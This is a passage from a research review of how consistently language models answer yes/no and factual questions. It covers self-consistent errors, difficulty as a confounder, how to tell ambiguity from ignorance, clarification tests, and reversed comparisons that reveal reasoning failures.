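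Both maximums come from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on math. For GPT-4.1, the two figures were 3% and 15% on grade-school math, and 14% and 30% on hard factual questions. These changes don't show up in averages because gains and losses cancel. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 16.9% of the questions under both the original wording and the majority decision, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions.

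Not all of these changes are between right and wrong, because answers to factual questions could also be marked "not attempted". Qwen3-0.6B got almost none of the hard factual questions right on any wording, but the verdict still changed on 9% of them. Nearly all of those changes must have been between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

### Right on one wording or right on all

Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions that a model gets right on at least one wording with the share it gets right on every wording. If a model answers ten questions and is right on every wording of five, only some wordings of three and no wording of two, the shares are 80% and 50%. They treat the higher share as an estimate of what the model knows and the lower one as what it can reliably use. In some cases, a model got 30% of questions wrong as originally worded but right on at least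 one other wording.

Adding more wordings can widen, but never narrow, the gap between the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in all of them. Lucky guesses on yes/no questions also widen this gap. With four wordings, a model that guesses at random will have a gap of about 88 percentage points.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors with a similar test. If some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, the paper concludes that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, the paper concludes that the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. The methods tested corrected the first kind of error far more easily than the second, which gives the distinction some practical support. On yes/no questions,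 however, lucky guesses would put nearly all errors caused by missing knowledge in the first group.

They also found that error detectors flagged replies such as "I don't know" more often than confident wrong answers. If a study counts both as errors, a detector can score well largely by flagging replies that already express uncertainty.

### Errors that stay the same

Checking whether a model's answers change can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. It can do worse than chance because self-consistent errors have zero measured entropy by definition, while some right answers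 vary between runs and so get higher entropy scores.

Other methods also had trouble detecting self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. A classifier trained on the model's internal states did better, at 0.75 to 0.86, when Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they may make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

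Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found that a model's wrong answers can be mostly stable. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as stable if it came up at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B was stably wrong on 18% of questions and unstably wrong on 1%. At a temperature of one, the figures were 16% and 4%.

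For a smaller model, the split between stable and unstable errors depended heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was stably wrong on 22% of questions and unstably wrong on 14%. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 7% and 29%, although average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. Most of the stable errors had become unstable, even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

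*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions altered in ten ways, including paraphrasing, translation and reordering the options. Inconsistent answers were wrong 34% of the time and consistent ones 6%, so inconsistency was a strong warning sign of error. But because about 90% of answers were consistent, they still accounted for 60% of all errors.

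Agreement between different models doesn't fully solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a larger model from another family. But Zhang and colleagues compared their two models on 4,264 combinations of a question and a kind of change, and both models were consistently wrong on 159 of them, compared with about 45 expected if they failed independently. The two results are compatible because a small overlap can still be well above chance. Some of the overlap may come from questions that are hard for every model.

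#### Bias and reasoning can make errors more stable

A response-form bias can make a model's answers consistent as well as inconsistent. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and math questions, with 50 runs per prompt. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs on 77% of the science entries, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Part of the agreement on the science questions depended on the position of the options. When a prompt is repeated with the options in the same order, this bias is present in every run, and the resulting agreement looks like confidence.

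Written reasoning may also make errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, with thinking on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions, the chance of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Thinking also made errors much rarer, so this isn't a reason to turn it off. The measure isn't useful for yes/no questions, because two wrong answers to the same question always match.

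The cause of stable errors is less clear. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that false stored knowledge produces errors with low uncertainty, while errors from missing knowledge, weak reasoning or randomness can often be detected. This is plausible, but Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, and Ding's result suggests that false knowledge isn't the only cause.

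A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models with more consistent answers about medical concepts were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after accounting for their scores on a medical benchmark. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict vulnerability.

### Difficulty can produce the correlation by itself

Hard questions tend to produce both more errors and more unstable answers, so errors and instability can be correlated even if neither affects the other. In a hypothetical set of 200 questions, 100 are easy, with 5% of majority answers wrong and 10% unstable, and 100 are hard, with 50% wrong and 60% unstable. If stable and unstable answers are equally likely to be wrong within each group, 44% of all the unstable answers are wrong, compared with 19% of the stable ones.

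Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether inconsistency predicts wrong answers in agents that search for documents, read them and then answer. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. Mehta called a question stable for a model if the agent took at most two different sequences of actions over the ten runs, and unstable if it took four or more. This measures changes in the agent's actions, not just in its final answer. The best consistency measure for each model predicted wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78.

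Mehta then sorted the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was on stable questions than on unstable ones.

| Model | All 200 questions | 132 easy | 32 medium | 36 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
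| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |

The gaps are smaller within nearly every group, and Mehta concludes that difficulty is the main confounder. The negative gaps on hard questions are less reliable. About 30% of the stable errors there were right answers marked wrong because they were worded differently, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne", and a more lenient marking rule made all four gaps positive. With difficulty treated as a continuous variable, the link between instability and error remained significant for every model except Claude.

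This correction may be too strong, however, because each model's own results made up a quarter of the difficulty score. Sorting questions by that score partly sorts them by whether the model got them right, which would shrink the gaps even if difficulty did not explain them.

Mehta's one result for yes/no questions is also hard to interpret. On 21 comparison questions, Llama was right in 80% of runs, but the most common answer made up only 62% of replies on average. If every reply had been a plain yes or no, the most common answer would have been at least as frequent as the right one, so the consistency measure must have counted some differently phrased right answers as conflicting.

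#### Instability on questions that a model gets right

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) avoid the circularity by defining difficulty as the share of other models that get a question wrong. They gave models competition math problems in seven altered forms, including a paraphrase, a dialogue and a Chinese translation, and measured how often pairs of answers disagreed. This disagreement correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for the average entropy of the model's tokens.

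The link remained among problems that the model had answered correctly in their original form, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.55 on the two sets. So when a model's right answer is unstable, other models often get the problem wrong. This supports the idea that instability reflects more than the model's own errors, but it also makes problem difficulty a serious alternative explanation for any link between instability and error.

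Two of the paper's examples show that the measure can miss inconsistency or exaggerate it. In one, the model got the original problem wrong but all seven altered versions right. The measure leaves out the original answer, so it recorded perfect consistency. In the other, the model got the original right, but the altered versions produced two right answers, three wrong ones and two replies with no readable answer. The measure treats a reply with no readable answer as disagreeing with every other reply, so those two replies account for 11 of the 17 disagreeing pairs. Part of the correlation with difficulty may therefore come from replies without a readable answer.

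### Why predicting errors doesn't identify their cause

Someone who only needs to decide which answers to check can use instability without knowing its cause. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, to between 87% and 88%. This rule left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered.

A question's difficulty doesn't show why the answers to it are unstable either. A question can be hard because few texts mention the fact, because the answer takes several steps or because the wording is unclear. We would therefore expect less stable answers to harder questions whether the cause is ignorance, reasoning failure or ambiguity.

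Suppose three models answer yes to both "Was Louise Farrenc born before 1805?" and "Was Louise Farrenc born in 1805 or later?" The first hasn't learned the date and is guessing. The second has a strong bias toward yes. The third has learned that she was born in 1804 but gets the second comparison wrong. Each gives one right and one wrong answer. If the three models contradict themselves equally often and are equally accurate on the questions they answer consistently, instability will predict their errors with the same AUROC, whatever caused the contradictions.

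Accuracy at each level of agreement is more informative. Take the yes/no questions on which seven of ten runs agree. If the majority answer is right on about 70% of them, agreement is a well-calibrated measure of confidence. If it is right on 95%, the variation is mostly noise around an answer the model usually gets right. If it is right on only 40%, the model is biased toward wrong answers on these questions. Mehta compared agreement with accuracy in this way and found calibration errors of 0.09 to 0.17, so the two matched only roughly. Even a perfect match wouldn't distinguish ignorance from reasoning failure, because a model that has all the facts can still reason incorrectly in three runs out of ten.

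## How can ambiguity be told apart from ignorance?

One way to tell ambiguity from ignorance is to ask what would settle the question. A record of Louise Farrenc's birth would settle whether she was born before 1805. But someone who knew everything historians know could still answer yes or no when asked whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. A model may give yes and no equally often in both cases, so its answers to the original question aren't enough to tell the two apart. Experimenters have to change the question, examine the model's internals or compare its answers with those of informed people.

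### Four sources of ambiguity

| Source | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | "Was that building finished before 1980?" | Learning which building the user means |
| A vague term | "Is a 30-minute commute long?" | Agreeing on a cutoff |
| Conflicting evidence | "Did the fall of Rome make most people in western Europe poorer?" | Better evidence, if anyone can find it |
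| Contested values | "Should university be free?" | Possibly nothing, since people can agree on the facts and still disagree |

More knowledge about the world would fully resolve an ambiguity only when it comes from conflicting evidence, and even then the knowledge may not exist yet. A model that had read every text on the Roman economy could still find the evidence balanced. When a question is worded unclearly, the model also lacks knowledge, but about what the user means.

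A question can be ambiguous in several ways at once. The question about the Middle Ages comes from a dataset of yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, one of three that Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) used in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They note that the collapse of Roman institutions supports a yes, while achievements in the Islamic world and the Carolingian empire support a no. "Dark Ages" also has several meanings, and "dark" is vague in most of them.

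Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* when it comes from ignorance and *aleatoric* when the model could not remove it by learning more. Some studies apply "aleatoric" to questions that a clarification would resolve, and others to questions that have several right answers however precisely they are worded. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the two-way division too crude and propose four sources of uncertainty instead. However, one of the four, "input uncertainty", includes both ambiguous questions and sensitivity to paraphrasing. This report needs to separate the two because sensitivity to paraphrasing is a property of the model rather than of the question.

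### Why a yes-probability of 0.5 can't tell them apart

A model might have a yes-probability of 0.5 because it lacks any information about when Farrenc was born, or because it has detailed information about the debate over the Middle Ages that supports both answers equally. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no calculation based on the model's probabilities alone can distinguish the two cases.

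They compare the model's probabilities with a "true" distribution of answers. For a yes/no question, let t be the true share of yes and p the model's yes-probability. The total uncertainty is then

H(t) + D(t, p),

where H is the binary entropy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance used earlier to compare wordings. The first term is the ambiguity of the question and the second is the model's ignorance.

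If the right answer is yes, t is 1, the ambiguity is zero and the ignorance is −log₂ p, where p is the model's probability of yes. In that case, a model with p = 0.5 has one bit of ignorance. If the question is evenly balanced, t is 0.5, so the ambiguity is one bit and the same model has no ignorance.

The proof extends this to every value of p. The true distribution could match the model's exactly, in which case the model's ignorance is zero. Or the right answer could be the one the model gives the lower probability, which is at most 0.5, so the ignorance would be at least one bit. For a model with a yes-probability of 0.9, the ignorance could be zero or 3.3 bits. Entropy, margin and log-odds depend only on p, and repeated runs only estimate p, so none of them can distinguish the two cases.

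#### When consistency does measure ignorance

Tomov and colleagues also prove that these measures work when every question has one right answer. In that case, high entropy guarantees some ignorance. If the entropy is at least 0.88 bits, neither answer has a probability above 0.7. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 0.7, so the ignorance is at least −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51 bits.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee knowledge, because a model can be confidently wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong often. Suppose a model gives one of the two answers a probability of at least 0.95 on 80% of questions. Each time that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss is at least 4.32 bits. If the average loss over all questions is 0.3 bits, confident errors can make up at most 0.3/4.32, or 6.9%, of all questions. At least 91%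 of the model's confident answers must therefore be right.

Both arguments fail for ambiguous questions. High entropy may mean that the model has correctly learned that the answers are balanced. The model can also perform well on average without most of its probabilities being near zero or one.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known true answer distributions. They took questions with several right answers and counted how often each answer appeared with the question's keywords in Wikipedia, using another model to check that the text supported it. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts gave 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They then compared pairs of questions and measured how often semantic entropy was higher for the one where the model's ignorance was greater. A score of 0.5 is chance. Across six models, the score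 was 0.73 to 0.91 on ordinary trivia questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on one ambiguous set and 0.57 to 0.67 on another.

These results depend on an odd definition of ignorance. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, but it counts as very ignorant because it never answers "fuel" or "oxygen". Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies even with unlimited data. The low scores may therefore partly reflect models that have learned all the answers but usually give the same one. The basic point about 0.5 doesn't depend on the counts, since a model can have that yes-probability either because it is guessing or because it has learned the case for both answers.

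#### Evidence that consistency can survive several right answers

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *MAQA*. They wrote or adapted 2,042 questions that each have several right answers, such as who judged the first season of "Britain's Got Talent", and found that entropy and agreement between repeated responses still helped to predict which answers were right.

Tomov and colleagues point out that the two studies asked for different things. Yang and colleagues asked for all the answers at once. A model that knows the three judges should name all three every time, so variation between runs is a sign of ignorance. Tomov and colleagues asked for one answer, so a model that knows all three components of the fire triangle can name a different one on each run. An ordinary yes/no question about the Middle Ages is like the second request, because it forces the model to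 pick one of two defensible answers.

The signal also weakened in Yang and colleagues' experiment. For Qwen1.5-7B, the AUROC of entropy for spotting wrong answers across all tasks fell from 0.69 on questions with one answer to 0.61 on questions with several. For a small Mistral model, it fell from 0.66 to 0.61. One task gave the models 5 to 15 yes/no questions and asked which had a true answer. On that task, the AUROC was 0.54 for both models, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 when they answered such questions one at a time. This drop can't be due to ambiguity, because each question had one right answer. Yang and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, models became overconfident after giving the first item in a list, which may explain the drop.

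The contrast suggests asking the model whether an informed person could defend "yes", "no" or both. For the Middle Ages question, "both" would be the only right answer, and alternating between "both" and "no" would indicate ignorance of the debate. Neither study tried this with yes/no questions.

### The clarification test

Another approach is to spell out what a question might mean and ask each version separately. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this test in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. In their example, one model clarifies "Who is the president of this country?" by adding, for instance, that "this country" refers to the US. The same model or another one then answers each clarified question several times. If the answers differ between clarifications, the original question was probably ambiguous. Any uncertainty that remains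 after a clarification probably comes from ignorance.

"Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" has at least two readings:

- "Did later writers call the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"
- "Were the Middle Ages a time of general cultural decline?"

Suppose a model's yes-probability is 0.95 on the first reading and 0.08 on the second. The average is 0.515, which has an entropy of about 1 bit. The entropies of the two readings are 0.29 and 0.40 bits, or 0.34 on average. The other 0.66 bits come from disagreement between the readings. The model looks almost completely unsure about the original question, but it has a fairly firm answer to each reading.

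If 0.95 and 0.08 came from two paraphrases of the question about cultural decline, the same 0.66 bits would be evidence of wording instability but not of ambiguity. To distinguish the two, an experimenter should write several paraphrases of each reading. The table shows three hypothetical models, each with a total uncertainty of about 1 bit.

| Likely explanation | Yes-probabilities, reading A | Yes-probabilities, reading B | Within wordings | Between paraphrases | Between readings |
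|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.12, 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Wording instability | 0.95, 0.08 | 0.95, 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Ignorance | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

#### How well the test works

Hou and colleagues tried the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search queries that people had labeled as ambiguous or clear. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered. Disagreement between the answers to different clarifications identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy on the original question. With clarifications from the dataset's human annotators, the AUROC rose to 0.90. The hardest part was therefore finding the possible readings. Many of the ambiguities are subtle, and some can be noticed only by checking several Wikipedia pages.

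The test also flagged some clear questions as ambiguous. Disagreement between clarifications should be almost zero for a clear question, but it averaged 0.28 with GPT-4's clarifications, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous questions. A clarification can change the answer by hinting at it, or by adding a detail the user didn't intend. Clarifying the question a second time is a useful check. Hou and colleagues found much less disagreement in the second round, as expected if the first had removed most of the ambiguity.

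The result also depends on how much weight each reading gets. If only one clarification in ten concerns what later writers called the period, and the rest concern cultural decline, the disagreement in the example falls from 0.66 to 0.26 bits, although the model's answers are the same. For a yes/no question, reporting the yes-probability for each reading as well as the total would be more informative.

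A more serious limitation is that clarifying the wording doesn't resolve conflicting evidence or contested values. Even after a user explains that they are asking about cultural decline, the collapse of Roman institutions is evidence of decline and the achievements of the Carolingians are evidence against it. A well-informed model might have a yes-probability of 0.5 on that reading, and the test would count this as ignorance. Hou and colleagues treat the remaining uncertainty as ignorance only on the assumption that unclear input is the sole source of ambiguity. The test can therefore provide good evidence that a question is unclear, but a negative result doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

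### Can the model's internal activations reveal ambiguity?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues looked for signs of ambiguity without rewriting the question. They tested whether six uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy and the probability of the most likely answer, could predict a model's errors. On questions with little ambiguity, answers with higher semantic entropy were wrong much more often. On highly ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether the entropy was high or low.

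Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers, because the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after 21. A predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of an error. When they added an estimate of how ambiguous the question was, the predicted chance fell to zero.

Uncertainty measures were poor at detecting the ambiguity itself. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, all six had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55, close to what Hou and colleagues found for semantic entropy. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did better, at 0.71 to 0.73. The activations evidently contain information about ambiguity that the spread of answers doesn't. This doesn't show that the model recognizes ambiguity, since a classifier could also learn which topics or kinds of question the annotators tended to mark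 as ambiguous.

The advantage was much smaller on the yes/no questions with conflicting evidence, where classifiers using activations scored 0.49 and 0.60 and the uncertainty measures scored 0.50 to 0.57. The dataset has just 234 training questions, which may be too few for a classifier to learn from. Another possibility is that conflicting evidence affects activations differently than unclear wording does, or not at all.

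Those yes/no questions also show why error is a poor guide to uncertainty when both answers are acceptable. Every model scored 100% on the ambiguous questions because the answer key accepts both yes and no, so all the errors came from the clear questions. Judging by the reported accuracies, the test set had only 18 of these. Llama got three right, when guessing would give about nine. Knowing which questions were ambiguous therefore made errors almost fully predictable. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the prediction score from 0.50 to 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

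### Stable answers can hide ambiguity

A model can answer an ambiguous question consistently by picking the same reading every time. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Don't You Know?* by testing three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third leaves out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?"

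The models were right on 65% to 69% of the questions with a single answer. When a question was missing information, they overwhelmingly chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence instead of asking what the user meant. Some models chose the same interpretation on every run and others alternated, so whether a model's answers agreed across runs was not a reliable sign of ambiguity.

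Asking models to state their confidence worked better. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed clear questions with ambiguous ones, this was the best method for the largest model, Qwen 14B, and the second best for Gemma 12B. The test counted a confident answer to an ambiguous question as an error, because the model should have asked for clarification. So the larger models' stated confidence gave some sign of the problem, even though they had answered anyway. Goloburda and colleagues caution that commercial models may behave differently, for instance because they can ask the user to clarify.

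Older models also settled on one answer when several were possible. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 if each number is four more than the last, or with 15 under another rule on the list they supplied. They asked for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule. The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Choosing at random among the valid answers would have produced a match 9% to 15% of the time.

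All of those answers came from greedy decoding, which outputs only the most probable token at each step. Bartsch and colleagues could see token probabilities only for text-davinci-003, which almost always ranked the other valid continuations above the invalid ones. The model consistently preferred one answer but still gave some probability to other correct ones. The yes-probability is therefore worth recording even when a model's answers never change, although written reasoning can push it close to zero or one.

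### What human disagreement can show

A question may well be ambiguous if informed people disagree about it. Court cases are a good source of such questions because the judges are experts who have read the same arguments. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarized each case in five paragraphs, changed the names and presented both sides' arguments with equal strength. Three other models then decided which side should win, 20 times per case at a temperature of zero.

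Claude 3.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave to the arguments or interests. In one case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", a vague standard that some answers treated as met and others did not.

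This is good evidence that a model can contradict itself without reasoning badly, but weaker evidence that ambiguity determines when it will. The judges had split on all 500 cases, but Claude gave the same verdict 20 times in a row on 447 of them. The models also tended to be unstable on different cases. All three were unstable on 24, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. If the difficulty of the case were the main cause, the overlap should have been larger. The study included no unanimous decisions, so we can't tell how often the same models would contradict themselves on legal questions with a clear answer.

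Ordinary survey respondents are a less reliable guide to ambiguity than judges. They may disagree because they don't know the answer. If half of a crowd says that Farrenc was born before 1805 and half says she wasn't, that shows only that few people know her date of birth. They can also agree on an ambiguous question because the same reading occurs to all of them.

People also contradict themselves, even on questions about their own preferences. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer, while random answers would give 50%. The rates in a 1948 voting survey were similar, between 11% and 33%.

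The 23% alone doesn't show whether everyone wavers a little or some people answer at random, and the same is true of a model's rate of repeat instability. Jenke and King argue that most people have real preferences, but that their answers include some randomness that neither better questions nor firmer opinions would remove. In four experiments, improving the wording of questions from a national election survey made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers.

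Another of Jenke and King's experiments, described by the trade publication PPC Land, left little room for ambiguity. They told respondents that there was a three-in-four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country, then had them choose between A and B in four separate elections. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of people chose B at least once. People also changed their answers more often under time pressure, almost half the time when they had two seconds to answer a question, compared with 26% when they had six.

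Human disagreement therefore has to be compared with a noise floor, just as a model's does. If everyone in a group leans the same way and gives that answer with a probability of 0.87, two people will disagree 23% of the time. One person asked twice will change their answer equally often, so disagreement at that level is not evidence of ambiguity. If the group is evenly split, two people will disagree 50% of the time. If each person still changed their own answer only 23% of the time, that would show that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Those differences could still come from ignorance, so they are evidence of ambiguity only if the people are well informed.

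Datasets that collect one label per person can't separate stable disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's own answers. Li and colleagues found a correlation between human disagreement and Qwen's inconsistency on negated questions, but it is hard to interpret because some of the disagreement among the 100 labelers may have come from people who would have chosen differently if asked again.

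## What would show that a contradiction is a failure of reasoning?

A contradiction is good evidence of a reasoning failure only if the model had everything it needed to answer and nothing else is likely to have pulled the answer. Checking this takes a premise test with four conditions:

- The model gives each premise correctly and with high probability, on repeated runs and in several wordings.
- The question has only one reasonable reading.
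- The questions are balanced, so that a lean toward "yes", "no" or a printed position can't produce the result.
- The conclusion is still wrong, or the answers still conflict, more often than repetition alone would explain.

### Applying the test to the Eiffel Tower question

The experimenter first asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and when the Titanic sank, each in several wordings and over many runs. If the model almost always gives 1889 and 1912, the experimenter then asks four yes/no questions comparing the dates, naming the events in both orders and using both "before" and "after". The right answer is yes to two of these questions and no to the other two, so a model that always says yes gets half right. The last three columns show hypothetical models.

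| Question | Right answer | Strong lean toward yes | Believes the tower opened in 1920 | Reads "after" as "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Eiffel Tower open before the Titanic sank? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the Titanic sink before the Eiffel Tower opened? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the Titanic sink after the Eiffel Tower opened? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Did the Eiffel Tower open after the Titanic sank? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

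The model with the false date gets everything wrong but never contradicts itself. Asking it separately about the tower would have exposed the mistake. The model that misreads "after" contradicts itself even though it has both dates right and no bias toward "yes" or "no".

The premises also limit how doubtful the conclusion can reasonably be. If the conclusion follows from two premises, it can be false only if at least one of them is false, so

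P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − P(first premise is false) − P(second premise is false).

A model that gives 1889 a probability of 0.97 and 1912 a probability of 0.98 should therefore give "the tower opened first" a probability of at least 0.95. With ten premises at 0.95 each, that minimum falls to 0.5, so an error at the end of a long chain is weaker evidence of bad reasoning.

### Facts that a model knows but fails to combine

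Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published version of this test in *Composition Collapse*. They used 79 historical facts, each in four wordings. They counted a question only if the model answered consistently on every wording of each fact and got each sub-question right on its own. The simplest questions asked for the order of two events more than 50 years apart. Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12% of 25 and DeepHermes-3 on 47% of 19. The three models' factual answers were about equally stable, so knowledge of the dates doesn't explain the gap.

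Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check failed a stricter check that tested the facts in several wordings. In an ordinary test, those cases would have counted as fair tests of reasoning.

The questions on longer chains are less convincing. Qwen2.5 failed on 70% of questions with four facts and 81% of those with eight, but some of the questions look faulty. One example should have only one event between the end of the First World War and the moon landing, but the Cuban Missile Crisis and the discovery of penicillin both fall in that period. When Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures, they attributed 28% to scoring or formatting. They also recorded only the most probable answers, so the experiment doesn't show how confident the models were. A bias toward "yes" can't explain errors in ordering events, but a bias toward the event listed first might.

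Sub-questions can also be ambiguous. *Operadic consistency* (2026) compares a model's direct answer with the answer it reaches by working through sub-questions. In one case, the model correctly named Sicyon as the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides. The next sub-question was meant to lead to "Greek mythology", but the model took it as a question about geography and answered "Corinthia". Its direct answer was right, so the mismatch was a false alarm. In another case, the question called for the husband of a film's female star, and the model's direct answer was Clark Gable. Working in steps, the model identified the star as Vivien Leigh and named her real husbands. The wrong direct answer looks more like a failure to combine known facts.

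### Opposite comparisons that get the same answer

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 4,834 pairs of reversed comparisons, such as whether book A is longer than book B and whether book B is longer than book A. Each model reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times. A pair counted as contradictory if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched the model's lean toward yes or no on that type of question. The share of contradictory pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 6.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

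The written reasoning often changed to fit the answer. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages in all ten runs and again answered yes. Its figure for *House of Leaves* was about 700 pages for both questions.

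These results don't rule out ignorance, because Arcuschin and colleagues deliberately chose obscure people, places and works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking said in 25 of 25 runs that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and in 23 of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but when asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave answers from 1987 to 2013. With thinking turned off, it said it didn't know. A model that doesn't know a date and tends to answer yes can easily make up one that supports a yes.

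The results also don't rule out response-form bias, since a lean toward yes or no is part of the definition of a contradictory pair. In Llama-3.3-70B, a simple classifier could use the model's activations from before the reasoning began to predict about two-thirds of the variation in this lean between types of question.

#### Reasoning that is right until the final word

Sometimes the reasoning was right and only the final yes or no was wrong. When asked whether one Syrian place was south of another, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered incorrectly in seven of ten runs, although every step before the final answer was correct. The example that Arcuschin and colleagues print seems to be paired with the wrong question, because its "no" would be the right answer to the question shown.

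An automated judge found this kind of flip in 94% of the contradictory pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off and in 69% of those from GPT-4o-mini. These labels are rough, since automated judges agreed only moderately on the categories. Missing knowledge can't explain the flips, because the final yes or no conflicts with facts the model has just written. A failure to infer isn't a good explanation either, because the model has already stated the right conclusion. More likely, the model mixes up which way round the question was, or a bias toward one word overrides the conclusion.

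#### Ambiguity in the remaining pairs

Arcuschin and colleagues filtered their questions for ambiguity, which lowered the range of contradiction rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. One of them then checked a sample without seeing the filter's labels and judged about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous. Seven of the 16 configurations had contradiction rates below 0.5%, so ambiguity could in principle account for all of their contradictions. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually said both that Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad is smaller than Mérida. The Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 27 km² and the English one as 59 km².

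### Puzzles that supply the facts

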